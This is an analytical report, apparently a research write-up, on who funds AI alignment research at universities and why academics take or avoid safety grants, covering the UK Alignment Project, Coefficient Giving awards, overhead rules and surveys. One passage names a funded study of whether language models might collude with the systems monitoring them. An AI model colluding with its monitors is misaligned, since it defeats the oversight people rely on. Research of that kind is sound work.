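Several other governments have put money into alignment through the UK's Alignment Project. Its coalition includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR and Australia's industry department, as well as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is separate from the AI Security Institute.

A shared programme makes sense for a country with few alignment researchers, because the country doesn't have to find reviewers or design an application process itself. However, researchers can apply from any country, so a government can't count on its money going to its own universities.

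No European Union body is among the British programme's named funders, but European academics could apply if their university qualifies for grants from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. The programme was therefore an important source of public money for German and Dutch alignment researchers in 2025.

### Public and philanthropic totals

The most recent year with large programmes of both kinds is 2025. The available figures cover individual programmes, and some mix public with private money:

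| Programme | Amount | Source of money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's safety programme, first round, 2023 | $10.9 million | NSF, with help from Open Philanthropy | Robots, vehicles and other learning systems |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | At most about £4 million | UK government | Society's resilience to AI |
| Alignment Project, 2025 round | Over £27 million | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Alignment |
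| Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call | About $40 million planned | Philanthropy | Technical AI safety |

The Alignment Project awarded about $36 million (at $1.33 to the pound). Even if governments supplied all of it, they gave less than the $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned to spend through a single call for proposals. If governments supplied half, they gave about $18 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend through that call.

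The comparison is rough because the $40 million was a plan, and some of it could go to nonprofits and to subjects other than alignment. On the government side, it omits the Challenge Fund, any alignment projects within general science programmes, and what ARIA and the Canadian institute spend on their own programmes. On the philanthropic side, it omits Open Philanthropy's other safety grants, Schmidt Sciences, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation. These omissions probably don't reverse the result for money aimed specifically at alignment, but they make any exact ratio unreliable.

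The imbalance was greater in the United States. Neither of the two federal programmes described here took applications in 2025, so an American professor who wanted public money for alignment had to seek it from NSF's general programmes or from Britain. AI Forge should reduce the imbalance, but DARPA expects to make only several awards a year. Six awards at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million would cost $9 million, less than NSF and Open Philanthropy together spent on the first round of their programme in 2023.

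## Which academics took safety funding

If funding terms decide which academics work on AI safety, researchers with discretionary money should take more safety funding, because they can cover missing overhead themselves. Computer scientists should also take more, because their labs are used to company gifts, as should junior faculty and students whose awards are exempt from overhead rules. Universities that waive overhead should have more recipients than those that don't. Professors who have to pay staff for several years should take less, because most of the grants end too soon.

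Public records allow only a weak test of these predictions. They list people who accepted money, but not those who declined it or never applied, and they don't show who had a discretionary account. The limited evidence weighs against the prediction about staff. The other patterns could easily have arisen for reasons unrelated to funding terms.

### Coefficient Giving's academic grants

In November 2025, a page of Open Philanthropy's grants database listed 25 grants, nearly all for work on risks from AI. Seven, worth about $13 million (44 percent of the money), went to universities. More than two-thirds of that came from two grants, $5.4 million to Oxford and $3.6 million to MIT for research on AI's trends and impacts. Open Philanthropy says the four-year Oxford grant supports postgraduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty working on the technical side of AI governance.

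Ten grants to named academics or their labs show in more detail who took safety funding. The information comes from the funder's records, copies of those records and university announcements, so the sample favours publicised awards.

| Recipient | Field | University | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | Theoretical computer science | Texas at Austin | $1,650,000 | 3 years |
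| Jacob Steinhardt (2019) | Machine learning | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years |
| Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox | Philosophy and computer science | Texas at Austin | $885,000 | 2 years |
| Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory | Robotics and human-AI interaction | UC Berkeley | $775,000 | Not stated |
| Daniel Kang | Computer science | Illinois | $680,000 | Not stated |
| Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi | Computer science | Waterloo and Carleton | $412,500 | 2 years |
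| Daniel Brown | Computer science | Utah | $140,000 | Not stated |
| Samet Oymak | Electrical engineering and computer science | Michigan | $100,000 | Not stated |
| Anqi Liu | Computer science | Johns Hopkins | $94,600 | Not stated |
| Gabriel Weil | Law | Touro | $19,783 | Not stated |

Nine of the ten grants went to computer scientists or people in neighbouring fields. The exception was Weil, whom Open Philanthropy funded for legal research on AI governance. This fits the prediction, but Open Philanthropy was mostly paying for technical research on AI, so computer scientists would probably have dominated whatever the funding terms. There is also little sign that a habit of taking gifts explains the pattern. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* calls the award to Tarsney and Knox a gift, and the other records that describe a payment call it a grant, though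 foundations often use "grant" for both.

The amounts suggest that several universities accepted overhead at the full 10 percent limit. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* lists $1,650,000 for Aaronson, which is $1.5 million plus 10 percent. The grants to Steinhardt, to Poupart and Ganapathi, and to Liu also match budgets in whole thousands ($1,010,000, $375,000 and $86,000) plus 10 percent. Nine of the ten amounts in the table are multiples of $100. Four of those nine fit this pattern, while only about one in eleven would by chance. The amounts don't show who paid the rest of the overhead.

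Researchers can win safety grants even if their university refuses to waive overhead. MIT and Michigan, two of the three universities that NIH named as refusing overhead rates below their federal rate, both have recipients here. Both do a great deal of AI research, so they might have won more grants under a more generous overhead policy.

The prediction about staff is the least accurate, because professors who need staff do take these grants, although they may hire fewer people than they would like, or for less time. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* says Steinhardt's grant was meant to let him fund students. Supporting a Princeton student cost $62,500 a year, and at that rate his $1,010,000 would pay for about five students for three years. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) says the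 two will work with their PhD students and a postdoc. Their budget would support about three people for two years.

Several of the grants were too small to support a research group. Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research* records $140,000 for Brown's work on checking whether an AI system shares human values, which is enough to cover one student's costs for about two years. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 for Oymak's research on controlling and overseeing AI systems.

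Liu's grant addressed a different obstacle, the time it takes to learn a new subject. It paid for course buyouts, which release a professor from teaching, so that Liu could explore and prepare for safety work. It also paid for an AI safety retreat for Liu and the group's PhD students, according to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*. A professor with a full teaching load might need time away from teaching more than a higher overhead rate.

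The records can't test the prediction about junior faculty, because they call almost every academic "Professor" whatever their rank.

### What the 2025 call funded

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a full list of the awards from its 2025 technical safety call. Only three awards clearly came from that call. One is $1.1 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, for collaborations with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures. Any academics among those researchers would have received support through Redwood and would not appear in a list of university grants.

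The other two went to Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science at Ohio State University, according to Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025). *Event Recap* (2026), from TDAI, a research institute at the university, reports that Ohio State faculty had received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving by March 2026. The money supports research on why AI systems generalise badly, how agents behave in unintended ways, and whether language models might collude with the systems that monitor them. If all the Ohio State money came from the call, the awards identified so far would total about $1.9 million, less than 5 percent of the $40 million Open Philanthropy planned to spend.

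Other grants may also have come from the call. Oymak's subject matches one of the call's research areas, and Aaronson's grant dates from May 2025, a month after the deadline. The call does not appear in either grant's record, so the field, rank and institution of most of the call's winners remain unknown.

Ohio State faculty have also won grants from more than one funder. Sun shares a $500,000 award from Schmidt Sciences with colleagues Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin, and Sachin Kumar received $92,364 from the same funder. The university employs staff who introduce faculty to foundations and keeps a database of more than 800 private funding opportunities. Good administrative help could explain these grants just as well as favourable overhead rules could.

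The $40 million call was only part of a rapid expansion in funding. Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2025, its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of work.

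Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives wider totals, which include security and efforts to bring people into the field. They were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and the funder expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest grants it describes went to organisations outside universities:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving
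- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research
- $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI

The one academic example is Coefficient Giving's initial $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, establish an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. A new institute can hire and set its own budget without a university's approval, so this kind of grant may avoid most of the frictions. However, very few academics are in a position to start an institute.

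### Who won Alignment Project awards

The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The 60 winners came from only 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one application in thirteen succeeded. The programme evidently drew plenty of applicants despite its monthly payment in arrears, fixed terms and quick start, though better terms might have attracted different ones.

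Announcements by the institute and the winners' institutions describe eight of the 60 projects. One belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The other seven involve twelve named academics, only a few of whom work mainly in machine learning.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who both hold named chairs in economics, will study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who work in physics and applied physics at Stanford, will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Two more projects involve Stanford professors of management science and engineering, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy is working on a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system. He and Ramesh Johari have also joined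 a project on human preferences led by John Duchi, an associate professor of statistics and electrical engineering.

In Canada, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang will apply statistical methods to misbehaviour that emerges in training and to rare failures that ordinary tests miss. According to Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, each receives $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for one year, with an option to extend for another. That is much less than the programme's average of roughly £450,000, but the award also includes computing.

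Most of these academics are well established, and Kong and Jiang already hold CIFAR research chairs. This fits the prediction that academics with other funding find it easier to take a safety grant. It also fits the simpler explanation that experienced researchers write stronger proposals, which matters when twelve of every thirteen are rejected.

An award to researchers in Germany is evidence against this, because a short grant should deter new group leaders who have people to pay. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead research groups at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and two of them had joined only in September and October 2025, around the time full applications were due. Their two-year grant fully supports five researchers, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

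The eight projects are 13 percent of the total and are not a random sample. The AI Security Institute picked three of them to show the range of its portfolio, which makes the winners look more varied than they are. Stanford appears three times partly because one of its departments published an announcement.

### The survey by AI Safety Support

The best-known evidence on what academics want comes from an early 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helped people enter the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry. This surprised the analyst, and it would count against the view that money is the main thing keeping academics out of AI safety.

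Survey respondents were grouped by their answers to "What best describes your current situation?" Other questions covered what information they were missing (answered by 27 academics and 38 people in industry), what would help them (31 academics and 89 people in industry), and why they weren't working on AI safety. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry more often wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and credentials.

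With only 31 people in one group and 89 in the other, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance, even if both groups were random samples. Neither group was random. The organiser spread the survey as widely as possible and estimated, from the timing of replies, that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Many of the academics may therefore have been students or people who already cared about the subject, and few may have been professors with a lab to support.

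The result also provides little evidence about overhead or grant length, because the survey had no questions about either. An academic may worry less about funding because a university already pays their salary, while an engineer who leaves a company needs a new income at once. And someone who hasn't yet found a project has no reason to think about grant terms.

The organiser also remembered that somewhere between 20 and 70 percent of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. This result may matter more because it suggests that some people never reach the stage at which a university's overhead policy could stop them, although the range is very wide and from memory.

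No published survey appears to have asked professors whether overhead, grant length or hiring rules made them turn down safety money. In a later survey of people who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, only 2 of 61 said they would seek funding next, but most were looking for a job, internship or fellowship, so their answers don't show whether these rules deterred professors.

### What professors have said

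Named professors have said very little in public about accepting safety money, mostly in their universities' press releases. Poupart said his team was grateful for Coefficient Giving's "visionary support" in exploring the risks of systems that coordinate several AI agents. Recipients are unlikely to use such announcements to complain about the overhead rate.

No named professor appears to have said publicly that they declined a safety grant because of its terms. The closest evidence is the list of anonymous questions that applicants sent to the UK AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences about hiring delays and one-year contracts, but those applicants were still interested in the grants. Claims that low overhead or short grants drive professors away are therefore based on university rules, arithmetic and anecdote.

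Two researchers have interviewed larger numbers of academics, though not about funding. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers during a postdoc and found that only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment. Some thought it important and wanted to work on it, while others felt unqualified or wanted to see more published research first. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, spoke to more than 100 academics and found that those with less experience were more sympathetic to AI safety concerns.

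### Other reasons academics might stay away

**A lack of suitable problems** could keep academics from taking safety funding even if a funder paid full overhead, because a professor needs a question that their methods can answer. Before its 2025 round, the AI Security Institute published problems written for particular disciplines. One problem for economists was to treat alignment as a game between a person and an AI system that may have abilities the person doesn't know about. It cited a 2005 paper by Bergemann and Morris, who later won an award. Although this is only one case, it is better evidence for this explanation than any available for the effect of overhead.

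**Doubts about the risk** could also explain who applies. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers with five years' experience or less rated the dangers of advanced AI higher than their seniors did. If junior academics turn out to take more safety money, the reason could be their beliefs rather than their exemption from overhead rules.

Reputation may matter if a professor expects colleagues or a tenure committee to look down on AI safety. Hobbhahn found that papers already accepted by the academic community were a good way to introduce researchers to the subject, which suggests that academic standing matters. But there is no good measure of how many people are deterred by worries about reputation.

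**Funders' own networks** may decide who hears about the money and who gets it. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which counted 226 of Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, written for a project that wants to widen access to funding, describes established funders as best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and opportunities already in their networks. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI gives grants only to researchers whom trusted experts nominate.

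Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* instead attributes most gaps in the field to a shortage of promising applications. Both explanations can be true, since people outside a funder's circle may not know they could apply.

### Whether safety grantmakers have the right experience

Critics argue that people who make AI safety grants have almost no experience of conventional philanthropy, and that this makes their choices too informal. A traditional foundation may publish its criteria, score each proposal against them and tell applicants why they failed. Without such a procedure, the critics say, grantmakers can end up favouring people and kinds of work they like. Grantmakers also can't learn much from results, because nobody will know for years whether a grant reduced the risk from AI. The critics have mostly had AI governance grants in mind, but the same worry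 applies to a professor whom no grantmaker has met.

The backgrounds of Coefficient Giving's technical team partly support the criticism. Of the four members MATS lists, program officers Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau were AI safety and machine learning researchers, Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck came from the consultancy Bain, and Ben Bateman spent six years at GiveWell. None of their short biographies mentions a traditional foundation. In junior grantmakers, the team looks for research papers, relevant education and time at a safety organisation, as well as general skills such as good judgement.

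Hiring researchers to evaluate proposals is defensible, because a grantmaker from an arts or housing foundation could not judge whether an experiment on deceptive models would work. NSF asks outside scientists to review proposals for the same reason. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also marked its favourite research areas and explained what it wanted in each, so technical applicants had far more guidance than critics suggest. But Open Philanthropy admitted in the call that its choice of areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew, which is close to what the critics fear.

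Coefficient Giving also defends informality as a way to move quickly. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, because the funder wants the people who know most about each case to decide. That helps a professor who has to make a student an offer next week, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a bias.

The Alignment Project shows that a safety funder can be more formal without being very slow. Its staff judged every proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, then sent the shortlist to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Applicants were due to hear within five weeks of the full deadline. Nobody can yet say whether its grants will produce better research than Coefficient Giving's.

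### How to separate funding terms from other causes

The best test would use a rule change at Harvard. If funding terms matter, applications to funders that pay 10 percent should have fallen among professors subject to Harvard's 15 percent minimum since it began in November 2025, but held steady at Harvard's other schools and at Stanford. Doubts about AI risk would not suddenly grow only in the two parts of Harvard that the rule covers. Coefficient Giving could make this comparison from its records of expressions of interest, ideally including people who dropped out after being invited to apply.

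Other comparisons would test the rival explanations. The Alignment Project offered every applicant the same terms, so if suitable problems matter most, it should have received more applications from the disciplines for which it wrote specific problems. If networks matter most, winners of open calls should have had fewer earlier ties to the funder than people whom grantmakers found on their own. A funder could test grant length directly by randomly offering some approved applicants two-year grants and others four-year grants, then recording who accepted and whom they hired.
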